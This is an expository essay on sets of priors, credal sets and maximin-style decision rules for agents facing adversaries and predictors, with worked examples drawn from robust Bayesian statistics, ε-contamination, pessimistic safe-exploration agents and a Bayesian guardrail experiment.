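# Sets of priors as a foundation for agents that face adversaries and predictors

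## What a set of priors is and why an agent might use one

In robust Bayesian methods, an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and looks for choices that work acceptably well under every distribution in the set. Statisticians developed these methods to check how far a conclusion depends on a debatable starting assumption. Philosophers used similar mathematics to describe people whose evidence does not support exact odds. More recently, learning theorists have applied these ideas to agents whose environment contains other agents, some of which may work against them or predict their actions.

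### The agent with a single prior

A standard Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. When it learns that E is true, it updates by Bayes' rule, so the new probability of X is the old probability of X and E together, divided by the old probability of E. It values an option by its expected utility, which is the sum over possible outcomes of utility times probability.

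Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6 and gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. Its probability of heads on the first toss is 0.45. If the toss lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.6 hypothesis to 0.30/0.45 = 2/3, and the probability of heads on the next toss to 0.5. If it lands tails, the probability of heads on the next toss falls to about 0.41. Suppose also that after the first toss the agent may buy, for 0.45, a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss is heads. Buying gains 0.05 in expectation after heads and loses about 0.04 after tails. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation. The agent's best policy is to buy after heads and decline after tails, which is worth 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 before the first toss.

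Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* explains the classic defence of the single prior, which comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti and is based on betting prices. An agent with a degree of belief of 0.7 in a proposition must be willing to buy or sell, for 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true. An opponent who can combine such trades can make the agent lose whatever happens if, and only if, the agent's prices break the probability axioms. Avoiding such losses requires the agent's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another, but not to be accurate.

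### Realizability, and how other agents undermine it

Bayesians usually assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can represent and that the prior gives it a probability above zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that one guarantee holds without this assumption. If a hypothesis starts with probability 1/8, the agent's total logarithmic loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than three bits, no matter how much data the agent sees. But this only compares the agent's predictions with those of hypotheses it already has. When all of them are wrong, the agent's probabilities can oscillate forever, and its estimates of something as simple as an average can be arbitrarily bad.

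The two-hypothesis agent runs into this if the tosses come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on). It assigns a probability above 0.999 to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.6 after 31 tosses, and to the hypothesis that it is 0.3 after 63. These swings continue forever, and the agent's confidence in each hypothesis peaks just before a long run that favors the other.

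A richer class of hypotheses would fix this particular failure, but it is much less clear what would fix it when the environment contains agents as complex as the learner. One obstacle is size, because an agent that models its whole environment in detail must also model itself in detail and, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent can't fit inside its own head. Another is that the environment may react to the model. They imagine someone mapping a road still under construction while the builders read the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so that no map would be accurate. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if both players can predict each other better than chance.

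*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version with two learners, Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may itself fall outside H. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Game theorists call the search for a rich class that avoids this the grain of truth problem.

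Realizability can hold among equals. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a class that contains every computable strategy and also the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device, and that randomises wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but there is no way to tell at any given stage how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues present this as a general solution, while Kosoy and Pathak still consider it an open problem to find a general and natural class. Either way, an agent with limited computing power and a deadline will probably have a prior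 that leaves out the truth.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

Such an agent can still describe part of its environment and leave the rest open. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's uncertainty. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it contains every weighted average of its members. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, the credal set is the whole interval, including the endpoints. The agent assigns no probabilities to the points in the interval, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

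Each distribution in the set gives a bet its own expected utility. The lower expectation of the bet is the smallest of these values:

lower expectation of *f* = minimum, over all *p* in the set, of the expected utility of *f* under *p*

Consider two sides of a wager on the coin.

| Option | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility at 0.3 | Expected utility at 0.6 | Lower expectation |
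|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back heads | +6 | −4 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Back tails | −6 | +4 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent using the maximin rule, which picks the option with the highest lower expectation, declines the bet. The agent that assigns probability 0.45 to heads values betting on heads at +0.5 and accepts.

The worst distribution in the set depends on the bet. The worst probability of heads is 0.3 for someone backing heads and 0.6 for someone backing tails, so no single prior reproduces both valuations. The two bets held together cancel out and are worth exactly 0, although their separate lower expectations add up to −3. Lower expectations don't always add the way ordinary expectations do, because different bets can have different worst-case distributions.

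Credal sets also have a betting interpretation. C. A. B. Smith in 1961, and Peter Williams independently in the 1970s, dropped de Finetti's requirement that an agent's buying and selling prices be equal. An agent with this credal set pays at most 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and sells one for no less than 0.6. Between those prices it need not trade. Wheeler stresses that this extends the Bayesian framework rather than abandoning it, since the two prices are equal when the set has one member.

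Some common human choices fit a set and no single prior. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. With the credal set of all possible proportions, the lower expectations of a prize of 1 are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, then 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", which matches both preferences. (Some experiments suggest the pattern is rarer than its fame implies.)

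### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good argued that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. Later writers credit Good with a "black box" picture, in which an agent has precise probabilities inside it but can extract only comparisons such as "X is more likely than Y". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Good probably did not mean the box literally.

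Robust Bayesian statistics developed from a similar practical worry. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". In a standard example, an expert judges that an unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below 0, and has an even chance of being between −1 and 1. Both a normal and a Cauchy distribution fit those judgements. They look similar in the middle, but the Cauchy has much heavier tails. If a measurement with standard normal error is 1, the normal prior gives an estimate of 0.69 and the Cauchy prior gives 0.52. If the measurement is 4.5, the estimates are 3.09 and 4.09. The second pair depends heavily on the tails, about which the expert gave no opinion.

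The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a rational agent often should treat more than one probability function as permissible for computing expected utilities. He called the set of permissible functions a credal set, and he took it to be the agent's actual state of belief rather than an incomplete description of a single hidden function. An agent can decline to name a single probability because it clearly judges that the evidence does not warrant one, and not because it is confused about its own mind.

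Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* combined these ideas into a general theory of lower previsions, which are in effect the highest buying prices for gambles. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) note that lower previsions meeting Walley's coherence conditions correspond one to one with closed convex sets of distributions. Walley's prices are therefore mathematically equivalent to the lower expectations in the table.

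### Two readings of a set

Good, Berger and Levi disagree about much else, but all take the set to describe the agent's own opinion, or the limits of it, as when the agent cannot pin down its prior. On the other reading, the set describes what an opponent may do. Grünwald and Halpern model the decision as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set, and show that equilibrium play leads the agent to the maximin choice. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, likewise let an adversarial environment choose from the set attached to each action. Their examples include a household robot working around people, and a system managing investments while other traders learn from its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense. The traders are real opponents, but the people around the robot are only hard to predict, and treating them as an adversary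 is a way to get a guarantee that holds whatever they do.

The arithmetic of lower expectations is the same on both readings, but much else differs, including which distributions belong in the set. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, each of which someone could sensibly hold, from a reasonable class of priors, in which only the behaviour of the whole class matters. A sensitivity check requires a class of reasonable priors. In a set that describes an opponent, the distributions must be moves the opponent could make, but they need not be opinions anyone could sensibly hold.

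Whether the chance of heads can change between tosses also matters. Suppose the agent may bet on the coin a thousand times. If one unknown chance governs every toss, the agent can watch for a while, estimate the chance and back the favourable side. But if an opponent can reset the chance before each toss, it could stay at 0.6 for a long stretch and then fall to 0.3 on the toss where the agent first bets on heads.

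The readings also allow different choices. The philosopher Katie Steele has argued that if an agent has a precise prior but cannot see it clearly, its rational choices must be best under some member of the set. No member makes both Ellsberg preferences best, so a hidden precise prior cannot justify them. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people have these preferences because they suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. They show that an ordinary single-prior model of a game can produce the same choices. An agent facing an opponent therefore does not necessarily need a set of priors, since it could place a single prior over the opponent's strategies. The case for a set is strongest when the agent has no adequate list of strategies to place a prior over, which is again a failure of realizability.

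### Adversaries and predictors

An adversary here is a real or imagined opponent who picks a distribution from the set to hurt the agent. A predictor is a part of the environment that responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous vehicle's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system's known behaviour. The standard example in philosophy is Newcomb's problem, in which someone decides whether to fill a box based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

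A predictor need not be hostile. For example, a driver who expects another car to be cautious may leave it more room. An adversary may know nothing about the agent's policy. An opponent can also be both, as in rock-paper-scissors against someone who forecasts the agent's moves well.

A plain credal set handles an adversary but can misrepresent a predictor. Suppose other drivers cut in at 80% of merges when they know a car always gives way, and at 30% when they know it gives way only half the time. Each cut-in lowers the car's utility by 1, and nothing else affects it, so the first policy is worth −0.8 and the second −0.3. If a single credal set containing every rate from 30% to 80% is applied to both policies, the lower expectation is −0.8 for each, and the second no longer looks better. The set contains the right distributions but doesn't specify which policy leads to which response. Infra-Bayesianism,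 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning and choice built on generalised credal sets and maximin, restores that link by letting the set vary with the policy.

### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone who specifies or judges an agent of this kind has to answer several questions, and the order matters because early answers limit later ones.

1. Choose the set. Something has to justify 0.3 to 0.6 over a wider or narrower interval.
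2. Choose a decision rule. Ranking options by lower expectation is one way to get from a set to a choice, and it has rivals.
3. Settle what the opponent can see. An agent that tosses its own coin to decide gains little if the opponent moves after seeing the result.
4. Update on evidence. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately is the obvious method, and it can leave the agent less certain than before.
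5. Keep later choices in line with earlier plans, which a single prior secures automatically and a set does not.
6. Represent any predictors, so that the link between policy and response survives.
7. Learn over repeated rounds, against a benchmark that an adversary does not put out of reach.

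## Deciding which distributions belong in the set

An agent whose credal set for a coin runs from 0.3 to 0.6 has a guarantee that holds for every coin in that range but not for a coin at 0.65. Widening the range extends the guarantee to more coins but can weaken it, because adding distributions to a set can reduce the lower expectation of a bet but never raise it. The designer therefore needs a reason to stop widening the range. When the set describes an opponent, that reason has to be a limit on what the opponent can do, and the standard constructions differ mainly in which limit they assume.

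### Limits on probabilities, dependence and averages

A designer can set a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each outcome and include every distribution within those bounds. For Ellsberg's urn, where the opponent is whoever filled it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 2/3 for both blue and yellow.

Intervals are easy to state, but they can't express a comparison between the probabilities of two outcomes. Suppose all an agent knows about a different urn is that blue is at least as likely as yellow. The tightest intervals are 0 to 1 for red, 0 to 1 for blue and 0 to 1/2 for yellow. These allow an urn that is half red and half yellow, which the agent knows is impossible. The lower expectation of a bet that pays +1 on blue and −1 on yellow is 0 given what the agent knows, but −1/2 given the intervals, because they let the opponent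 choose that impossible urn.

Sometimes the agent knows how often each of two things happens but not how they go together. Say two backup generators each fail on 10% of days, and the agent loses 100 if both fail at once. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of days and the expected utility is −1. With no assumption about dependence, the chance of a double failure can be anything from 0 to 10%, and the lower expectation is −10. This opponent cannot make either generator less reliable, but it can make the failures coincide. (Sets of this kind cause further trouble when the agent sees one event before betting on the other, since the observation could point either way.)

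A moment constraint fixes an average and lets the opponent choose any distribution that matches it. If damage lies between 0 and 100 and averages 2, the probability of damage of 50 or more can be as high as 4%. The worst distribution puts probability 0.04 on exactly 50 and the rest on 0. If the agent also knows that the variance is 4, the limit drops to about 0.17%.

Statisticians often prefer a family with a few adjustable numbers, such as bell curves with a range of means and variances. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) warns that limited information cannot justify what such a family assumes about the tails, which was also the trouble in Berger's example. But if a set fixes only finitely many features and leaves the rest free, as moment constraints do, the updated answer can vary widely across the set. The same kind of sensitivity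 analysis that found conclusions robust can then find them brittle. For an agent with a real opponent, the bell-curve family seems the worse choice, since few opponents have reason to produce bell curves.

### ε-contamination

Another construction starts from a base distribution *p* that the agent mostly trusts. The set contains every distribution of the form (1−ε)*p* + ε*q*, where ε is a fixed share of the probability and *q* can be any distribution. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) gives the motive from statistics, which is to get reasonable results even when the assumed distribution is only roughly right. If the set describes an opponent, the opponent has no influence with probability 1−ε and complete control otherwise. The agent has to know ε, but it doesn't need a theory of what the opponent would do with that control.

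The lower expectation is easy to derive. An option's expected utility is (1−ε) times its expectation under *p*, plus ε times its expectation under *q*. Only the second part depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* puts all its weight on the option's worst outcome. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the same fact geometrically: the set consists of all weighted averages of the distributions that place the whole of ε on a single outcome. So

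lower expectation = (1−ε) × base expectation + ε × worst outcome

The probability of an event ranges from (1−ε) times its base probability to that product plus ε. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (2026) takes this result from Wasserman and Kadane's 1990 work. If the base probability of heads is 0.45 and ε = 1/3, the range is 0.30 to 0.63, which is nearly the same as the coin's earlier interval.

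Option A pays 18 or 0 with equal chance under the base distribution, and option B pays 8 for certain. A's base expectation is 9 and its worst outcome is 0, so its lower expectation is 9(1−ε). B's lower expectation is 8, so A ranks higher only when ε is below 1/9.

That threshold is specific to contamination. The 2013 paper on Bayesian networks also describes the total variation class, in which every event's probability stays within ε of its base value. At ε = 0.1, contamination leaves A with 8.1, still ahead of B. But an opponent with a total variation allowance of 0.1 can move that much probability from the outcome that pays 18 to the outcome that pays 0, which leaves A with 0.4 × 18 = 7.2. A stops winning against this opponent at ε = 1/18. The threshold is lower because a total variation opponent can take probability only from the good outcomes, whereas contamination reduces the base probability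 of good and bad outcomes in the same proportion.

So far, the opponent cannot affect B's payoff. If the opponent can instead reduce every option to 0 when it has control, B's lower expectation becomes 8(1−ε), and A is better for every ε below 1.

| ε | Option A | Option B, if its 8 is safe | Option B, if the harm reduces it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 8.55 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 1/9 | 8 | 8 | 7.11 |
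| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Between these extremes, suppose the harm reduces A to 0 and leaves B worth *b*. Then A is the better choice as long as ε is below 1/(1+*b*), which is 1/2 when *b* is 1. The severity of the harm therefore matters much less than the difference in how it affects the two options.

### The meteor, and where to put a bad hypothesis

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy use the name "Murphy" for whatever force picks the worst case. In the comments, a reader asked about an agent that is learning which of several slot machines pays best while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor, without having to evaluate every possible catastrophe before pulling a lever.

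The reply was that something close to this happens anyway. Suppose the agent gives 95% to the hypothesis that the machines behave as normal, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including the meteor. If the meteor kills the agent whatever it does, the 5% hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. The last column of the table shows this case. A meteor that made everything wonderful forever would have no effect on the choice for the same reason.

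The reader objected that a meteor need not make all actions equally valuable. Tearful goodbyes would still be worth something, so an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of its time on them. The reply was that this is true of an agent with Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor comes at all, but not of an agent that gives the meteor hypothesis a small probability. The second agent would change its behaviour only where that meant giving up very little, for instance by calling its parents.

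Some made-up utilities show both halves of the argument.

| Action | No meteor | Meteor | Value if the meteor has probability 5% | Value if the meteor is Knightian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the machines | 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Say goodbye all day | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.1 |
| Call home, then play | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.05 |

The agent in the fourth column calls home and then plays, and the agent in the fifth says goodbye all day.

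An agent can combine hypotheses, each a set of distributions, in two ways. If the hypotheses have probabilities, the agent computes an action's lower expectation under each one and takes the weighted average. The worst case is chosen within each hypothesis, but the weights stay fixed. ε-contamination is an example, with weight 1−ε on a single distribution and weight ε on the set of all distributions. If the uncertainty between hypotheses is itself Knightian, the agent takes the smallest of the lower expectations instead. A hypothesis under which every action is worth 0 doesn't affect the ranking under the first rule, because it adds the same amount to every action's average. Under the second rule, if utilities cannot be negative, the same hypothesis gives every action a value of 0, so the agent cannot rank them.

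The agent adopted a set because it could not justify exact numbers, so giving the meteor a probability may seem inconsistent. This objection has little force when the harm is the same for every action, because any probability below 1 gives the same ranking and nobody has to defend the figure of 5%. It has more force when actions fare differently under the bad hypothesis, because the figure can then determine which action ranks highest, as it does for options A and B when B's 8 is safe.

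Probabilities and Knightian uncertainty can be nested in other ways. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) considers sets with a single prior over the cells of a partition and contamination inside each cell. Ellsberg's urn fits this form, with probability 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the cell that holds blue and yellow. If the base distribution splits that cell evenly, the lower probability of blue is (1−ε)/3 and that of "not blue" is (2−ε)/3, while those of red and "not red" stay at 1/3 and 2/3. Any doubt about the even split (ε above 0) therefore produces both Ellsberg preferences. In an experiment with hidden traps, Aryal and colleagues do the reverse, treating whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian and assigning ordinary probabilities to the payoffs within each kind of world.

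Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. Its set contains every distribution with that property, and Murphy controls the remaining bits. An agent can spread ordinary probabilities over many such hypotheses. It then needs the world to have one of these properties, which is a much weaker requirement than realizability.

### Sets cut from a posterior

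An agent can also get its set from data. It can fit several distributions and take all their weighted averages, as *Credal Learning Theory* does. Or it can update a single prior and keep the hypotheses that still have substantial probability. Cohen and Hutter (2020) used the second method for a reward-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. At each step, the agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and adds them to the set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

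Suppose five models have posterior probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. Option A is worth 9 under the three most probable models and 0 under the other two, and option B is worth 8 under all five. With β = 0.9, the set contains the first three models and the agent chooses A. With β = 0.95, the set also includes the fourth model, so A's lower expectation falls to 0 and the agent chooses B. An agent that instead averaged over all five models, weighted by probability, would value A at 8.28 and choose it. The set-based rule ignores models outside the set and gives no weight to the relative probabilities of those inside it, so a model with probability 0.05 can affect the choice as much as one with probability 0.50.

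The opponent here can use only models that the evidence has not yet made improbable. Cohen and Hutter remark that their agent looks as though it believes in an adversary, but they use pessimism to discourage novelty. An agent that avoids novelty explores very little, so they add a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. If the mentor would do better in that sampled world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0.

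The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. One possible model is a copy of the true model that matches it until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent can't distinguish the two models before E, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, *c*. If β is high enough, the copy is in the set. Any action that triggers E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even know that E would be bad.

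The probability that the agent ever breaks such a precedent on its own is at most (1−β)/(*c* × *w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the true model. A useful bound can require a β very close to 1. With *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, a β of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a higher *w*. If that raised *w* to 0.9, a β of 0.9991 would be enough for the 1% bound.

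The result assumes that the true model is in the agent's class, so the agent, though robust, still relies on realizability. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption innocuous for the class of all semicomputable models (roughly, those that a program can approximate from below), but no real computer could run the agent with that class. The theorem also applies whether E is good or bad, so the agent tends to avoid welcome novelties as well as disasters.

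Later work kept the cut posterior but changed how the agent uses it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) drops the reward and has the agent imitate a demonstrator. It gives the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, whereas the 2020 performance results hold only in the limit. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in its set gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. For example, if three models give one action probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and the only other action 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes this imitator as the baseline for systems whose training penalises departures from a trusted policy, because the penalty is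 unreliable when the baseline is an ordinary Bayesian imitator.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study what a mentor makes possible when some mistakes are irreparable. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the rate of asking and the shortfall in performance can approach 0. An agent with a mentor therefore still needs assumptions, but some of them are about the mentor instead of the world.

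### Signs that a set is too wide or too narrow

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned the cut posterior into a guardrail and tested it with sets of different sizes. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory in the set gives it too high a probability of harm. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it, so a smaller α means a larger set. In the test, an agent chose one of ten actions at each of up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. Rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, which gave 1,024 theories with equal prior probability.

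With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The theorem behind the method guarantees, with probability 1−δ, that the true theory never leaves the set if α is below δ times that theory's prior probability. In this test, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, well within the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The experiment is small, but it gives little reason to expect that a set width can be both provably safe and useful.

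A set that is too wide is fairly easy to detect because the options become indistinguishable. Their lower expectations all fall to the worst possible value, or a guardrail rejects every action. Cohen and Hutter have their agent test for this and call the mentor whenever every policy has a worst case of 0. They also cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

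The remedy depends on which distributions produce the minimum. If the opponent could not produce them, they don't belong in the set. If they describe a meteor that ruins every option equally, the designer can give that hypothesis a probability and leave the rest of the set unchanged. More data may not help. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. The copy of the true model in Cohen and Hutter's proof is such a theory, so the same feature produces both the protection and the overcaution.

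A set that is too narrow is harder to notice, because the agent's calculations still look orderly. The error eventually shows when the events are frequent. If a coin whose chance of heads is supposed to be between 0.3 and 0.6 lands heads 200 times in 1,000 tosses, the result is about seven standard deviations below what even 0.3 predicts. An agent that only compares the members of its set with one another will miss this and settle confidently on 0.3. It has to check how well the best member fits the data, or whether its average reward keeps falling short of the lower expectation it calculated.

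Rare disasters may give no such warning, and a check across all actions can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the guardrail's estimate of harm exceeded the true probability. Even with a large α, it did so much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate with the same α was usually too low.

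## Choosing a decision rule: maximin and its rivals

With a credal set, an option has a range of expected utilities instead of a single value. If one option's range lies entirely above the others, the choice is easy. Usually the ranges overlap, and the agent needs a rule for choosing between the options.

The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld has used three options to show how the main rules differ. Option A pays 1 if an event E occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Option B pays 1 if E doesn't occur and nothing if it does. Option C pays 0.4 either way. The credal set contains every probability of E from 0.25 to 0.75. If E has probability *p*, A has an expected value of *p* and B has an expected value of 1−*p*, so both range from 0.25 to 0.75, while C stays at 0.4.

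### Rules that rank the options

Maximin compares lower expectations, which are 0.25 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so it picks C.

The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility, with a weight α on the lowest. A and B score 0.25α + 0.75(1−α) = 0.75 − 0.5α, and C scores 0.4, so C wins when α is above 0.7, and A and B tie for first when it is below. At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 it is maximax, which uses only the highest expected utility. Leonid Hurwicz designed the rule for agents with no probabilities, and *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) states it in that form. Applied directly to the payoffs, the rule gives A and B a score of 1−α, and C wins when α is above 0.6.

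Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the set of distributions is smallest. An option's regret under a given distribution is the highest expected utility that any option achieves, minus its own. At *p* = 0.25 the best option is B, with 0.75, so A has a regret of 0.5 and C has a regret of 0.35. At *p* = 0.75 the best option is A, so B has a regret of 0.5 and C again has a regret of 0.35. The largest regret is 0.5 for both A and B and 0.35 for C, so the rule picks C.

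### Rules that only exclude options

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. A is best when *p* is at least 0.5, and B is best when *p* is at most 0.5. The rule therefore permits both but excludes C, which is never best because one of the other two is always worth at least 0.5.

Maximality permits an option unless a single alternative is better under every distribution. A is better than C only when *p* is above 0.4, and B is better than C only when *p* is below 0.6. At least one of them beats C at every value of *p*, but neither does so at all values, so maximality permits C. It also permits A and B, since each is best at some values of *p*.

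Interval dominance is looser still. It excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. All three options pass, because 0.75 is above 0.4 and 0.4 is above 0.25. The difference from maximality shows up if we add an option D, which is A with a fee of 0.05. Maximality excludes D because it is worse than A whatever happens. Interval dominance permits D because its range, from 0.20 to 0.70, overlaps the ranges of all the other options.

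| Rule | A and B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.25 | 0.4 | C |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | C |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A or B |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.35 | C |
| E-admissibility | each best somewhere | best nowhere | A or B |
| Maximality | no single option always better | no single option always better | A, B or C |
| Interval dominance | ranges overlap | ranges overlap | A, B or C |

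*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) compares most of these rules, and *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) reproduces a diagram from that survey ordering them by strictness. Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits, and interval dominance permits every option that maximality permits. An option that maximin picks always passes maximality but can fail E-admissibility, as C shows.

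### What else is on the menu

Some of these verdicts depend on which other options are available. Suppose the agent has only A and C. A's largest regret is then 0.15 (at *p* = 0.25) and C's is 0.35 (at *p* = 0.75), so minimax regret picks A. If someone adds B, the agent switches to C, even though it does not choose B. An opponent who controls the menu could exploit this by withdrawing B, which moves the agent from C, a safe 0.4, to A, which may be worth only 0.25.

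E-admissibility also depends on the menu. It permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but excludes C when both A and B are available. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider this an advantage of the rule. They show that pairwise comparisons can fail to identify which options are best under at least one distribution.

Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* sets out formal properties that distinguish such rules. Economists usually want choices to satisfy consistency conditions of this kind. Nehring's *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) argues that an agent seeking robust choices may legitimately violate them, because how robust a choice is depends on the alternatives. Maximin is consistent in this respect, since an option's lower expectation does not depend on what else is available.

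Vanessa Kosoy has remarked that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. For each distribution, the reduction adds a bonus to the value of every option. The bonus equals 1 minus the best expected utility available under that distribution, so it is 0.25 at *p* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.75, and 0.5 at *p* = 0.5. Every option is then worth 1 minus its regret. The lowest values are 0.5 for A and B and 0.65 for C, so maximin picks C, as minimax regret did. But a hypothesis is now a distribution together with a number that depends on the agent's utilities and options.

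### The complaint that maximality permits too much

Suppose the set is much wider, with *p* anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, and C pays only 0.02. For every *p*, at least one of A and B is worth at least 0.5. Yet maximality permits C, because C is better than A when *p* = 0.01 and better than B when *p* = 0.99. As the set widens, more options become incomparable in this way, so the rule may exclude hardly anything for an agent that knows very little.

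Maximin does no better in this example. The worst-case expected utility of A and B is 0.01 each, so maximin requires C, which maximality only permits. E-admissibility excludes C. Another remedy is to let the agent toss a coin between A and B. This has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever *p* is, as long as the opponent cannot react to the toss.

One defence of maximality is that passing its test is not an endorsement. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) explains that some theorists take such a rule only to reject options, and make no positive claim about the rest. An agent can then narrow the list by other principles. A second defence accepts that many options pass. If the evidence is that weak, most options really are open, and it would be backwards to adopt sharper beliefs just to get more guidance. Both defences are reasonable as accounts of rational belief,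 but a designer still has to specify what the agent does. The first defence leaves much of that choice to the principles that narrow the list.

### The axioms behind maximin

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin an axiomatic foundation in 1989. They consider options that assign a result to each possible state of the world, where a result may be a lottery with known odds. Two options can therefore be mixed. In each state, a half-and-half mixture of options *f* and *h* gives a 50% chance of *f*'s result and a 50% chance of *h*'s. Their axioms are as follows.

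1. The agent can rank any two options, and its ranking is transitive.
2. Certainty independence: the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when it prefers a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, for any *h* that gives the same result in every state.
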